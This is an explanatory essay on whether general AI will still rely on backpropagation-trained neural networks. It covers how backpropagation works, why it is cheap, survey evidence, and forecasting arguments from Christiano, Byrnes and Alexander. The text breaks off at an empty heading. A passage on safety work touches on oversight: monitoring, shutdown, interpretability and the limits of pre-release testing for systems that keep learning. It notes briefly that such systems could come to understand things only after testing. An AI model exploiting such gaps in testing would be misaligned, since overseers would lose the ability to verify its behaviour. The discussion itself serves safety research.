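# Will future general AI still contain neural networks trained by backpropagation?

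## What is a neural network trained by backpropagation?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Backpropagation is an algorithm that calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors. Training uses these calculations to adjust the weights. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026, including the language models behind chatbots, use networks trained this way. General AI means a system that can learn and do most intellectual work that people can. Some researchers expect it to contain networks trained by backpropagation even if much of the rest of the system changes, while others think it will need a different kind of learner.

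### Units, weights and layers

A single unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Many units also have a bias, a number that shifts the sum up or down. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) tre ​ats the bias as one more weight, on an extra input that always equals 1.

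The units in a neural network are arranged in layers. *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) gives the example of a network that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. A picture 100 pixels wide and 100 tall supplies 10,000 brightness values to the input layer. These feed a layer of a few thousand units, which feeds another, and so on up to an output layer of two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". If the second layer has 3,000 units and every input connects to every one of them, the connections between the first two layers alone have 30 million weights. Nobody could choose that many by hand, so the weights start out random and training has to find values that work.

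The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The difficult part of learning is determining what the units in these layers should do, because a labelled photograph specifies only the input and the desired output.

### Loss, gradient and the backward pass

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the output is. This number is the loss. For a network that should produce a particular value, Rumelhart and his co-authors used half the squared difference between output and target. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A positive entry means that raising the weight would raise the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

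new weight = old weight − step size × gradient entry

Then the procedure repeats, often many thousands of times. It isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights, because a series of downhill steps can end in a valley that isn't the lowest. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this in 1986, but they saw the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections opened paths around the barriers that had created these valleys.

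Computing the gradient is awkward in a network with many layers, because an early weight affects the output only through the layers after it. Working out which parts of a system caused an error, and should therefore change, is called the problem of credit assignment. Backpropagation solves it with the chain rule of calculus, which says that when one quantity affects another through an intermediate step, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates for the two steps. In *microgpt*, a guide to a complete language model in 200 lines of code, Andrej Karpathy (2026) explains the rule with speeds. If a bicycle goes four times as fast as a walker and a car goes twice as fast as the bicycle, the car goes eight times as fast as the walker.

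Backpropagation has two phases. In the forward pass, the network computes its output and the computer stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the loss and goes through the operations in reverse order, multiplying by the local rate of change at each one. Where a value feeds several later units, the contributions from all the routes add up. One backward pass gives the gradient's entry for every weight and takes an amount of computation comparable to the forward pass.

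### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the whole procedure has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

output = w₂ × max(0, w₁ × x)

Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and the target is 3. The hidden unit's value is max(0, 0.5) = 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of output minus target, which is 1 − 3 = −2.
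2. The output changes with w₂ at a rate equal to the hidden unit's value, 0.5. The gradient entry for w₂ is therefore −2 × 0.5 = −1.
3. The output changes with the hidden unit's value at a rate of w₂, which is 2. The loss therefore changes with the hidden unit's value at a rate of −2 × 2 = −4.
4. The sum inside max(0, z) is positive, so the function passes changes through unaltered, at a rate of 1. That sum changes with w₁ at a rate of x, which is also 1. The gradient entry for w₁ is −4 × 1 × 1 = −4.

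The calculations for both weights use the −2 from step 1. Backpropagation reuses results this way at every layer of a deeper network, so no weight needs its own calculation starting from the loss.

Both entries are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. A direct test agrees: with w₁ at 0.501 the output is 1.002 and the loss is about 1.996, a fall of 0.004 for a nudge of 0.001. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then gives these values:

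| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| w₂ | 2 | 2.1 | 2.20 |
| Output (target 3) | 1 | 1.89 | 2.49 |
| Loss | 2 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

The steps have to be small because the gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current weights. A step size of 1 would have sent w₁ to 4.5 and w₂ to 3, for an output of 13.5 and a loss of about 55. Training can also stall where the loss is flat. If w₁ had started at −0.5, the hidden unit and the network would both have output 0. The loss would have been 4.5, but both gradient entries would have been zero, so neither weight would have changed. In a large network, one such unit matters little because training still adjusts the weights of thousands of others.

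### How far the units resemble neurons

Rumelhart and his co-authors described their units as "neurone-like", and the units do loosely resemble biological neurons. Both receive signals through many connections of different strengths, respond to them in a nonlinear way, and have connections whose strength changes with experience. But the units lack most other features of neurons. Neurons mostly signal in brief pulses spread over time, whereas a typical unit outputs a single number. Neurons also come in many types, are surrounded by chemicals that alter how they respond, and do some of their computing in the branches that collect their inputs. The backward pass has no obvious counterpart in biology, and the 1986 paper acknowledged that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains".

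### Where the method came from

Backpropagation originated outside neural network research. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, trace its essence to control theory from around 1960 and class it as a special case of a general technique for differentiating computer programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) attributes what is apparently the first explicit description of the efficient method to a 1970 master's thesis by the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks. According to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), Paul Werbos first suggested in 1974 that the method could train neural networks, but did not publish the idea until 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed their own versions by the mid-1980s.

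Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were therefore not the first to invent the method, but their paper made it famous by showing what hidden units could learn. In one experiment they gave a network 104 facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each fact had the form "Colin has aunt" plus the name of the aunt. The network trained on 100 facts and then completed the remaining four correctly. The input had a separate unit for each person and carried no information about nationality or generation, but gradient descent still found these useful categories. After training, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, and another tracked which generation a person belonged to.

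Large practical success took another 26 years, through a period when much of the field had dismissed neural networks. According to MIT Technology Review, the delay was due to a lack of computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two of his Toronto students showed that deep networks trained by backpropagation beat the best existing systems at recognising images, and the rest of the field took notice. In 2017 a team of mostly Google researchers introduced the transformer, the arrangement of units that most language models still use.

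### Four parts that can change separately

The transformer replaced earlier neural network designs for language, but it is still trained by backpropagation. This was possible because engineers can change one part of a modern system without changing the others. Four of these parts matter for any forecast about general AI.

The most basic level is the network itself, a function made of layered units and weights. A system that learned by writing short symbolic programs would differ from today's systems at this level.

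A network's architecture is the pattern in which its units are connected. A transformer alternates between steps that bring in information from earlier positions in the text and small ordinary networks that process each position separately. A recurrent network feeds its own state back in as input at the next moment. The 1986 paper showed how to train a recurrent network with backpropagation by treating three rounds of the loop as three layers with identical weights and running the backward pass through all three. So an architecture better than the transformer could still be trained by backpropagation.

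The training objective defines what counts as an error. Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains a network with 4,192 weights this way on a list of about 32,000 first names, using single letters as tokens. There are 27 tokens, so assigning each the same probability gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is around 2.37, and the program can produce invented names such as "karia". Karpathy argues that commercial models, which may have hundreds of billions of weights, use the same core algorithm.

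The last part is the way the gradient is computed, the only part that the word "backpropagation" strictly refers to. Baydin and colleagues point out that any optimisation method, including an evolutionary algorithm, could in principle set the weights. A network trained by an evolutionary algorithm would still be a neural network, and it could still be a transformer that predicts the next token.

The optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights, is also separate from backpropagation. For years the usual choice was Adam, which adjusts each weight's steps using running averages of its recent gradients, but this has changed recently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes training most of the network with a newer optimizer called Muon and the rest with AdamW, a variant of Adam. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*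 (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW's final loss with about 52% of the computation, at a scale of billions of weights, but calls the evidence from later training stages mixed. Muon still needs a gradient. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a successor model, treats it as a form of gradient descent that transforms the gradient before taking the step. A headline about a new way to train AI may therefore refer only to a new optimizer.

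### The same backward pass in pretraining and reinforcement learning

Next-token prediction is only the first stage in making a current language model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the full sequence for a family of openly published models: pretraining on a large body of text, two further stages of similar training, finetuning on example answers, tuning on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Finetuning on example answers uses the same algorithm as pretraining, but with different documents.

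Reinforcement learning looks like an exception. A score is a bare number, perhaps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a checker that marks answers right or wrong has no derivative for the chain rule to use. The way around this takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the model gives response r with probability p(r), and r earns the score R(r). Training tries to raise the expected score, the sum of p(r) × R(r) over all possible responses. The score of a given response does not depend on the weights, only its probability does, so the gradient of the expected score is the sum of R(r) × ∇p(r), where ∇ stands for "the gradient of". The gradient of a logarithm gives ∇p(r) = p(r) × ∇log p(r), and so

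gradient of expected score = sum over r of p(r) × R(r) × ∇log p(r)

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model produces. A training program can estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them, and multiplying each score by ∇log p(r). Because the score is only a multiplier, the program only has to differentiate log p(r). The network computes log p(r) token by token, exactly as in pretraining, and backpropagation computes the gradient. Many practical versions first subtract an average score from each score, so that above-average responses become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

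*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes a generator that produces responses by running the network forward and a trainer that computes gradient updates from them. The generator takes most of the time and energy. Backpropagation can therefore account for a minority of the computing in this stage and still supply the gradient for every change to the weights.

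## What exactly is being predicted, and what depends on it?

The parts of a modern system can change separately, so the forecast that neural networks will persist can mean several things. Two people who seem to disagree about it may be making different predictions. It helps to distinguish three claims.

- The component claim is that general AI will contain at least one gradient-trained network that it cannot do without. A gradient-trained network is a neural network that got its weights by gradient descent, with backpropagation computing the gradients.
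- The core claim is that most of general AI's competence will lie in gradient-trained networks.
- The sufficiency claim is that larger versions of present methods will reach general AI with no new scientific idea.

The natural test for "cannot do without" is to imagine deleting every gradient-trained network from the system and putting nothing in its place. If the remainder could no longer both learn and do most intellectual work, the component claim holds. The deletion has to cover all the networks at once, because a system with ten similar networks might survive the loss of any one. The test applies to the system as built, so it leaves open whether somebody could later build an equally able one without such networks. It makes sense to limit all three claims to the first systems that qualify as general AI, since nobody could check a forecast about every one that will ever exist.

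### Which claim implies which

The core claim implies the component claim, because if most of a system's competence lies in gradient-trained networks, removing them leaves something well short of general AI. The sufficiency claim nearly implies the core claim. Present methods put most of a system's competence into a large gradient-trained network, and would do the same in a bigger system. But even if present methods were good enough to reach general AI in 2040, a different kind of learner could reach it first, in 2035.

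None of these implications holds in reverse. A system could use a planner made of logical rules for most of its reasoning and a trained network to read documents and interpret pictures. The component claim would be true of this system, because the planner could not work without the network, but the core claim would be false. Alternatively, somebody might find a new training objective that lets a network learn a trade from a few dozen examples, and still train the network by backpropagation. The core claim would then be true and the sufficiency claim false.

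So a person can reject the sufficiency claim and still accept the component claim, as some well-known critics of today's systems roughly do. Fortune (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, but the alternative he favours is also a neural network that learns by gradient descent. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, most of the startups trying to build a successor to language models are working on reinforcement learning or on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will unfold. Both approaches can still use backpropagation.

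Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* with a family tree that runs from neural networks in the 1950s through layered networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010 to the transformer in 2017. He asks which of these ancestors general AI will share with today's chatbots if it needs a "new paradigm". He thinks it will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, even if language models fall short. The tree helps locate a disagreement, but it assumes a single line of descent. It therefore has no single place for a hybrid system, such as the one the critic Gary Marcus expects, in Alexander's account, to combine deep learning with something else.

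The implications also constrain anyone's probabilities. If we ignore the chance that present methods would suffice but lose the race, then

P(component) = P(sufficiency) + P(not sufficiency) × P(component, given not sufficiency)

Suppose someone gives the sufficiency claim a 20% chance, and thinks that if a new idea is needed, there is a 90% chance that general AI will still depend on a gradient-trained network. Her probability for the component claim is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. If she became certain that present methods will not suffice, it would fall only to 0.90. To lower it much further, a critic would have to show that the missing idea would probably remove the need for gradient-trained networks.

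### Four hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a pure language model or a pure logic program, but harder to apply to real systems. Suppose that each of the following has reached general AI.

When a language model uses a calculator, the network writes out a sum, an ordinary program works out the answer, and the answer is added to the text the network is reading. Without the network, the system couldn't choose what to calculate or use the result, so the component claim holds. The core claim holds too, because arithmetic is a small part of what the system can do. But the core claim gets harder to judge as the tools get more powerful. If a network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a proof checker rejects the bad ones, deleting either part may ruin the system, so deletion doesn't show how much each contributes. A better test is to replace the network with the best non-neural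 way of proposing steps and count how many theorems the system can still prove. Even then, there is no agreed unit for competence across all intellectual work, so the core claim will always have more borderline cases than the component claim.

Evolution strategies train a network without a backward pass. The training program tries many random changes to the weights, scores each one, and moves the weights by an average of the changes in which better scores count for more. If every important network in the first general AI had learned this way from the start, the component claim and the core claim would both be false, even though the system was a neural network from end to end. This case matters because it separates the question of whether neural networks persist from the question of whether backpropagation does. Mixed training is more likely to cause arguments. If a company pretrained a network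 by backpropagation and used evolution strategies only for the last stage, most of the network's ability would still come from backpropagation, so the component claim should not count as having failed.

A network can also learn within its prompt. Suppose someone shows a language model twenty sentences in an invented language with their translations, and it then translates a twenty-first. The model has learned something without any change to its weights, which Transformer describes as "frozen in time" after training. This learning doesn't count against the component claim, because the definition concerns how the network got its weights, and those weights enable it to learn from the prompt. With random weights it would learn nothing. The component claim and the core claim both hold here, though a critic who thinks that general AI needs a different learning algorithm might still have a point.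 Whatever happens inside the network as it reads the twenty sentences need not resemble gradient descent, and it may be how general AI does most of its day-to-day learning.

The case is less clear if the system keeps notes in files and consults them later. After ten years of work, the notes might hold far more knowledge than the weights. The system would still need a network to read them, so the component claim would hold. But whether most of the competence still lies in the network depends on how much a different reader could do with the same notes.

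The last case is a plain program that a neural network wrote and that then runs without one. If that program is the general AI, the component claim is false. Producing the program required a gradient-trained network, but that doesn't make the network a component of it, just as the engineers who built the network aren't components. The answer changes if the program trains its own network when it runs, or if the original network remains available to write new code for each new kind of problem. In the second case, the network is part of the general AI because the program alone couldn't learn to handle the new problems.

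The component claim would be false if the first general AI still qualified as general AI after someone deleted every gradient-trained network in it. For example, a symbolic learner that used a trained network only to transcribe speech would refute the claim if it could also work from typed text. The claim could still be true if transformers fell out of use, researchers adopted a new optimizer, or progress in language models stalled for a long time. If nobody ever builds general AI, the claim will remain untested.

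### What the AAAI survey measured

The most familiar evidence of doubt among researchers is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. It surveyed its community for its presidential panel on the future of the field and received 475 responses. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general AI.

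AAAI asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", and Fortune kept close to that phrase. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed it to scaling up large language models. That is narrower, since current approaches also include robots that learn by trial and error and networks that learn from video. The headline's "dead end" also implies that nobody can extend current models to reach human-level intelligence, but AAAI's respondents gave no opinion on that. The panel concluded only that the answers suggest doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient.

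That is the sufficiency claim. Respondents who expected general AI to be a gradient-trained network with one new idea would have answered "unlikely", and so would those who expected no neural network at all. The 76% includes both groups in unknown proportions.

The sample is also a reason for some caution. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people, although Live Science applies it to all 475. AAAI warns of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI. The survey is also at least a year and a half old, which is a long time for a question about the limits of current approaches.

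In a less famous question from the same survey, which is closer to the core claim, AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques (explicit rules, logic and search, as opposed to learned weights) human-level reasoning would need. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, including 24.8% who said 75% or more, and 38.2% said 25% or less. The Decoder reports this as a belief that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. It is hard to know what the respondents were measuring, although on its face the result is a majority against the core claim. Half of the techniques might mean half of the code, half of the computation or half of the ability, and most of a system's code could be for symbolic search while a network did the difficult part. The question was also limited to reasoning, which is one part of general AI.

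Even taken at face value, the answers are not evidence against the component claim. A system that is 50% or 75% symbolic can still contain a neural network, and 76.9% of those who answered on reasoning rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important. AAAI's closest question to backpropagation was whether artificial evolution is a promising route to embodied AI, and 35% agreed. Evolution can design a robot's body or a network's architecture while backpropagation sets the weights, so this result is also weak evidence about whether backpropagation will persist. A direct question about persistence would have to describe the deletion test, or something like it, and ask whether the first general AI would pass.

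### Christiano's case for studying "prosaic" AGI

AI safety researchers had to take a position on these claims long before the AAAI survey, because they were trying to make systems safe that did not yet exist. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), proposed that they concentrate on "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The builders would still discover many details about architectures and training, and find out which of several known approaches succeeds. This idea is close to the sufficiency claim but slightly looser, because it allows for new engineering as well as greater size. Christiano expected that people would probably train such a system with reinforcement learning.

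Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He didn't claim it was likely, but argued that this chance was enough to justify working on its safety. One reason was that work could start at once. A researcher in 2016 could already write a program that might conceivably become very capable with enough computing power, and could ask how to make it safe. If AGI arrived without new ideas, nothing learned along the way would make the safety problem easier, so there was no point in waiting.

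Christiano also put an upper limit on how much productivity researchers lose by not knowing the design in advance. Suppose there are several possible designs, each needing its own safety method, and the most likely one has probability p. Researchers who concentrate on it have probability p of working on the right design, so knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as productive. If p is one quarter, they lose at most a factor of four. Christiano thought that most proposed safety methods depended only weakly on details such as the architecture. The transformer, introduced the following year, was the sort of change he expected good safety work to survive.

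Another of his reasons was timing. If AGI comes soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, because there is less time for new ideas to appear, and each hour of safety work also matters more. He guessed that an hour mattered perhaps ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years as if it came later. Some people thought it was impossible to make prosaic AGI safe, and he replied that showing this convincingly would be extremely valuable, because it would give developers a reason to coordinate or look for another approach.

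Christiano added that even if new ideas prove necessary, AGI will probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic system, and safety work would carry over to that extent. This argument depends on something like the core claim, not on the sufficiency claim, so the distinction matters in practice to people choosing what to study.

### Which safety work needs these networks

Interpretability, the attempt to understand a network's internal representations, depends on neural networks more than on backpropagation. A researcher records the values of hidden units on many inputs and looks for patterns that track a concept. In the 1986 family-tree network, for example, one unit separated the English from the Italians. The same analysis would apply to a network trained by evolution strategies, since it has hidden units too. A new architecture would break the tools that rely on the particular steps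 of a transformer, but probably not the general approach. The methods wouldn't apply to a purely symbolic program. Someone could read its code instead, although ten million lines of machine-written code might be no easier to understand than a table of weights.

Developers can shape a system's behaviour by training only if they can use a score or a loss to adjust it. Today's systems use backpropagation for this, but evolution strategies could use the same scores. To change the behaviour of a symbolic program, developers would have to edit its code or change what it searches for, and most of what laboratories have learned about finetuning would be useless. If a system kept learning after release, good behaviour instilled beforehand might not last.

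Much safety work needs neither neural networks nor gradients. Developers can test what a system does, limit the files and accounts it can reach, log its actions and shut it down, whatever is inside it. Research on which goals to give a system also applies to other kinds of learner. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. They required that solutions still apply to systems much more capable than those of the time, and ruled out any that rely on the system never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy. These requirements address growth in ability but not a change in the kind of learner, and a safety method could keep working under one change and fail under the other.

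Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, would be easier if general AI contained no neural networks. AAAI describes it as an important application of formal reasoning to computer hardware and software. For neural networks, researchers are pursuing narrower guarantees, such as proofs that small malicious changes to an input will not alter the output. The AAAI panel's chapter on safety raises the possibility that verifying ethical or safety requirements is hopeless in the age of neural networks. A general AI that was an ordinary program would at least be the kind of system these proofs were designed for, though somebody would still have to specify what "safe" means.

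### If the first dangerous systems work differently

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks most of his field is preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent, however much training and software developers add to them, and that the first truly dangerous AI will run a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex. He takes the cortex as proof that such a powerful algorithm is possible, because it consists of many repeated units of roughly similar design and lets people found companies and invent sciences that evolution never prepared them for. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so in his view this algorithm is still undiscovered. The essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* also assumes that the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and concludes that there is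 no reason to expect the two to improve with size and data in the same way.

Byrnes thus rejects the sufficiency claim outright, but his view's implications for the component claim are less certain. A cortex-like learner might well have units and weights, and whether it counted as a gradient-trained network would depend on the rule that changed the weights.

The practical consequences come mostly from Byrnes's estimates of how much hardware and research this type of AI would need. He guesses that a human-level version could learn from scratch on something like a single consumer graphics card. He also thinks that once the approach does anything impressive, superintelligence will follow within two years, after between zero and 30 person-years of further research. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build it, and rules that focus on giant data centres would accomplish little. Testing before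 release would also be less informative, because a system that learns continually might not understand something during the test but work it out a month later. He concludes that safety researchers have to do their work while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant.

Byrnes acknowledges that these figures are guesses. They rest on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he concedes that existing simulations of the cortex are toy models with no practical use. Other researchers think the cortex and the transformer do much the same thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. If they are right, developers may be able to extend a gradient-trained network with whatever today's systems lack.

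Alexander also takes a new paradigm seriously, but he expects the companies that regulators already watch to build the new systems with their usual data centres, whereas Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. Alexander argues that in the past, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue once the old one stopped turning computing power into results. When language models stall, he expects the large laboratories to try the alternatives they already know about and give the winner all their computing power, so that progress resumes from about where it left off. Which of them is right depends on how much computing power the new learner would need, and no working example exists to settle that.

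Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about language models and doesn't want to discourage others from preparing for them. But he thinks too many people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence, and he estimates their share at more than 95%. Christiano thought in 2016 that a chance somewhat above 10% was enough to justify a research programme on prosaic AGI. By that standard, anyone who gives Byrnes a 10% chance of being right should want more than 5% of the field working on that possibility.

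## Why is backpropagation so cheap compared with other ways to learn?

The component claim needs some reason to think that developers will still be training networks by backpropagation when general AI arrives. The most general reason is cost, and the argument has four premises:

1. A system with general competence needs a very large number of adjustable numbers.
2. Nobody can choose them by hand, so the system has to set them from feedback.
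3. The gradient shows how to change all of them at once.
4. Backpropagation computes the gradient for a small constant multiple of the cost of running the network, however many weights it has.

Mathematicians have proved the last premise, under conditions that ordinary networks meet. The other three are less certain. The argument for needing so many numbers is mostly about storage. A system that does most intellectual work has to know several languages, the methods of many trades and millions of facts. A learning algorithm might fit on one page, but this knowledge would not. However, the system could store it as sentences in a database or lines of code, which have no gradients. It could also learn some things without an error signal, for example by copying a fact into a file.

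### Why the cost doesn't grow with the number of weights

Suppose a program computes one number from n inputs in T operations. The standard method of finite differences estimates the gradient by running the program once normally, then once more for each input with that input changed slightly, so it takes n + 1 runs. Because the gradient has n entries, it seemed obvious until the 1980s that computing it would take about nT operations.

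Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* why computing the gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the work of the forward pass, however large the network is. The forward pass is a long series of small operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, and each takes only a few inputs. Once it has computed the values, finding an operation's local rates of change takes a small, fixed amount of work. For the product u × v, they are just v and u. The backward pass visits each link between two operations once, and does about one multiplication and one addition there. Its total work is therefore proportional to the number of links, which is at most a fixed multiple of the work of the forward pass.

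For example, the derivative of a product of 1,000 numbers with respect to any one of them is the product of the other 999, so computing every derivative separately takes about a million multiplications. Backpropagation computes them all with about 3,000 multiplications, 999 in the forward pass and about twice as many in the backward pass.

Published values for the multiple vary because people count different things. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that it is at most 3 if you count only multiplications and divisions between non-constant quantities. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states their theorem for the size of an arithmetic circuit, with a limit of 5. Baydin and colleagues cite a result from Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther's textbook that, for computer programs in general, the multiple is below 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

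In a neural network's forward pass, each weight multiplies one value and the unit adds the result to its sum, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, each weight takes part in two more multiply-and-add steps, which makes 4 operations. One step computes the weight's own gradient entry, and the other carries the error back to the layer below. The usual estimate is therefore that training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, against 2 for running the network. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate leaves out some work, such as the comparisons a transformer makes between positions, which matter more in long texts.

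Backpropagation's efficiency depends on there being many weights and only one loss. Running the chain rule forwards instead of backwards gives the effect of one weight on every output, so it would need a billion passes to cover a billion weights. The efficiency also stops at the gradient. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, has n² entries, and Gasnikov and colleagues put the computation it needs at around n × T by standard methods, which for a billion weights is again something like a billion runs.

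### A billion weights without a backward pass

If one run of a billion-weight network takes a hundredth of a second, estimating the gradient for a single training step by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network takes about 116 days. Backpropagation computes that gradient in about three hundredths of a second.

A zeroth-order method can use much less computation by moving all the weights at once in a random direction, measuring how fast the loss changes, and multiplying the direction by that rate. In the two-weight network from the first section, the gradient was −4 for w₁ and −1 for w₂. Raising both weights together changes the loss at a rate of −5, so the estimate is (−5, −5). Raising w₁ while lowering w₂ changes it at a rate of −3, so the estimate is (−3, 3), which has the wrong sign for w₂. The average of the two estimates is (−4, −1), which equals the gradient.

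Two directions are enough for two weights, but the estimate is much less accurate with a billion. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) put the similarity between one such estimate and the true gradient at order 1/√N for a network with N weights. With a billion weights that is about 0.00003, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient.

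Averaging many estimates improves accuracy only slowly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows that averaging over n random directions in a network with d weights gives an estimate whose squared length is, on average, (d + n − 1)/n times that of the true gradient. The estimate is right on average, so the extra length is noise, and the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n/(d + n − 1)). For a network with a billion weights, reaching a similarity of 0.1 takes about ten million directions, each requiring two runs of the network.

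| Method, for a billion weights | Cost in runs of the network | Similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | About 3 | 1 |
| Nudging each weight | 1,000,000,001 | Close to 1 |
| One random direction | 2 | About 0.00003 |
| Ten million random directions | 20 million | About 0.1 |

Even a similarity of 0.1 gives little improvement. On a smooth loss, the improvement that a well-chosen step can guarantee is proportional to the square of the similarity, so those 20 million runs give about 1% of the improvement from one true gradient step. A single direction gives about a billionth. Averaging doesn't make the method more efficient, because ten million directions take ten million times as much computation as one and yield about ten million times the progress. It does allow many machines to work at once, which saves time but not computation.

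The random method's disadvantage grows with the size of the network. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the number of directions needed to keep the noise at a fixed level is proportional to the number of weights. The computation for each run also grows in proportion, so the computation per step grows with the square of the network's size. Doubling the network doubles the computation for a step of backpropagation but quadruples it for the random method.

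### Lower bounds and effective dimension

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves limits on zeroth-order methods, which use values of the loss but not its gradient. It covers convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl, with noisy data. Getting within ε of the lowest loss takes on the order of 1/ε² steps if each step supplies a gradient. If each step supplies only two values of the loss, it takes about d/ε² steps, where d is the number of adjustable values. With a single noisy value per step, the worst case is d²/ε² or more. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no method that uses pairs of loss values can beat d/ε² on every problem in the class.

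Duchi and colleagues note that the two approaches would need the same amount of computation if each entry of a gradient took as much as one evaluation of the loss. Their limits give gradients an advantage only because backpropagation computes all d entries with as much computation as a few evaluations.

The limits concern the hardest problems in a class, and training a real network may be much easier. Malladi and colleagues found evidence of this when they fine-tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, using one random direction per step. On 7 of 11 tasks, the best variant of their method came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it. Their method ran for 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 used for ordinary fine-tuning, but this is far below the 13-billion-fold slowdown that the number of weights suggests.

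Their explanation is that random noise does harm only in directions where the loss curves, so if the loss is nearly flat in most directions, most of the noise has no effect. They measure this with the effective rank of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. Suppose that, out of a billion directions, 100 have a curvature of 1 and the rest are perfectly flat. The effective rank is then 100, and the slowdown is roughly a factor of 100. The flatness has to be extreme, because if the other directions each had a curvature of just one millionth, they would add about 1,000 to the effective rank.

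Malladi and colleagues could not feasibly measure the effective rank of a large language model directly, so they assumed that it was small and proved what would follow. Some of their results fit the assumption. Training far fewer weights did not make learning much faster, although it should have if speed depended on the number of weights. A result in *ZO-Act* (2026) also fits this assumption. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, its zeroth-order method did best on both Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B when it restricted each update to the smallest subspace tested.

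This method may work less well when a network starts from random weights. The proof assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on a closely related objective, and the method worked only with a prompt that made the new task resemble the old one. The model had already done most of its learning through backpropagation. Wang and colleagues also report that in networks that sort inputs into k classes, most of the gradient lies in a subspace of only k dimensions. A random search would be easier in so few dimensions, but the subspace seems not to contain what the network needs to learn. When other researchers restricted training to that subspace, the loss stopped falling, and when they removed it, training went on as well as before.

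### Steps that have no derivative

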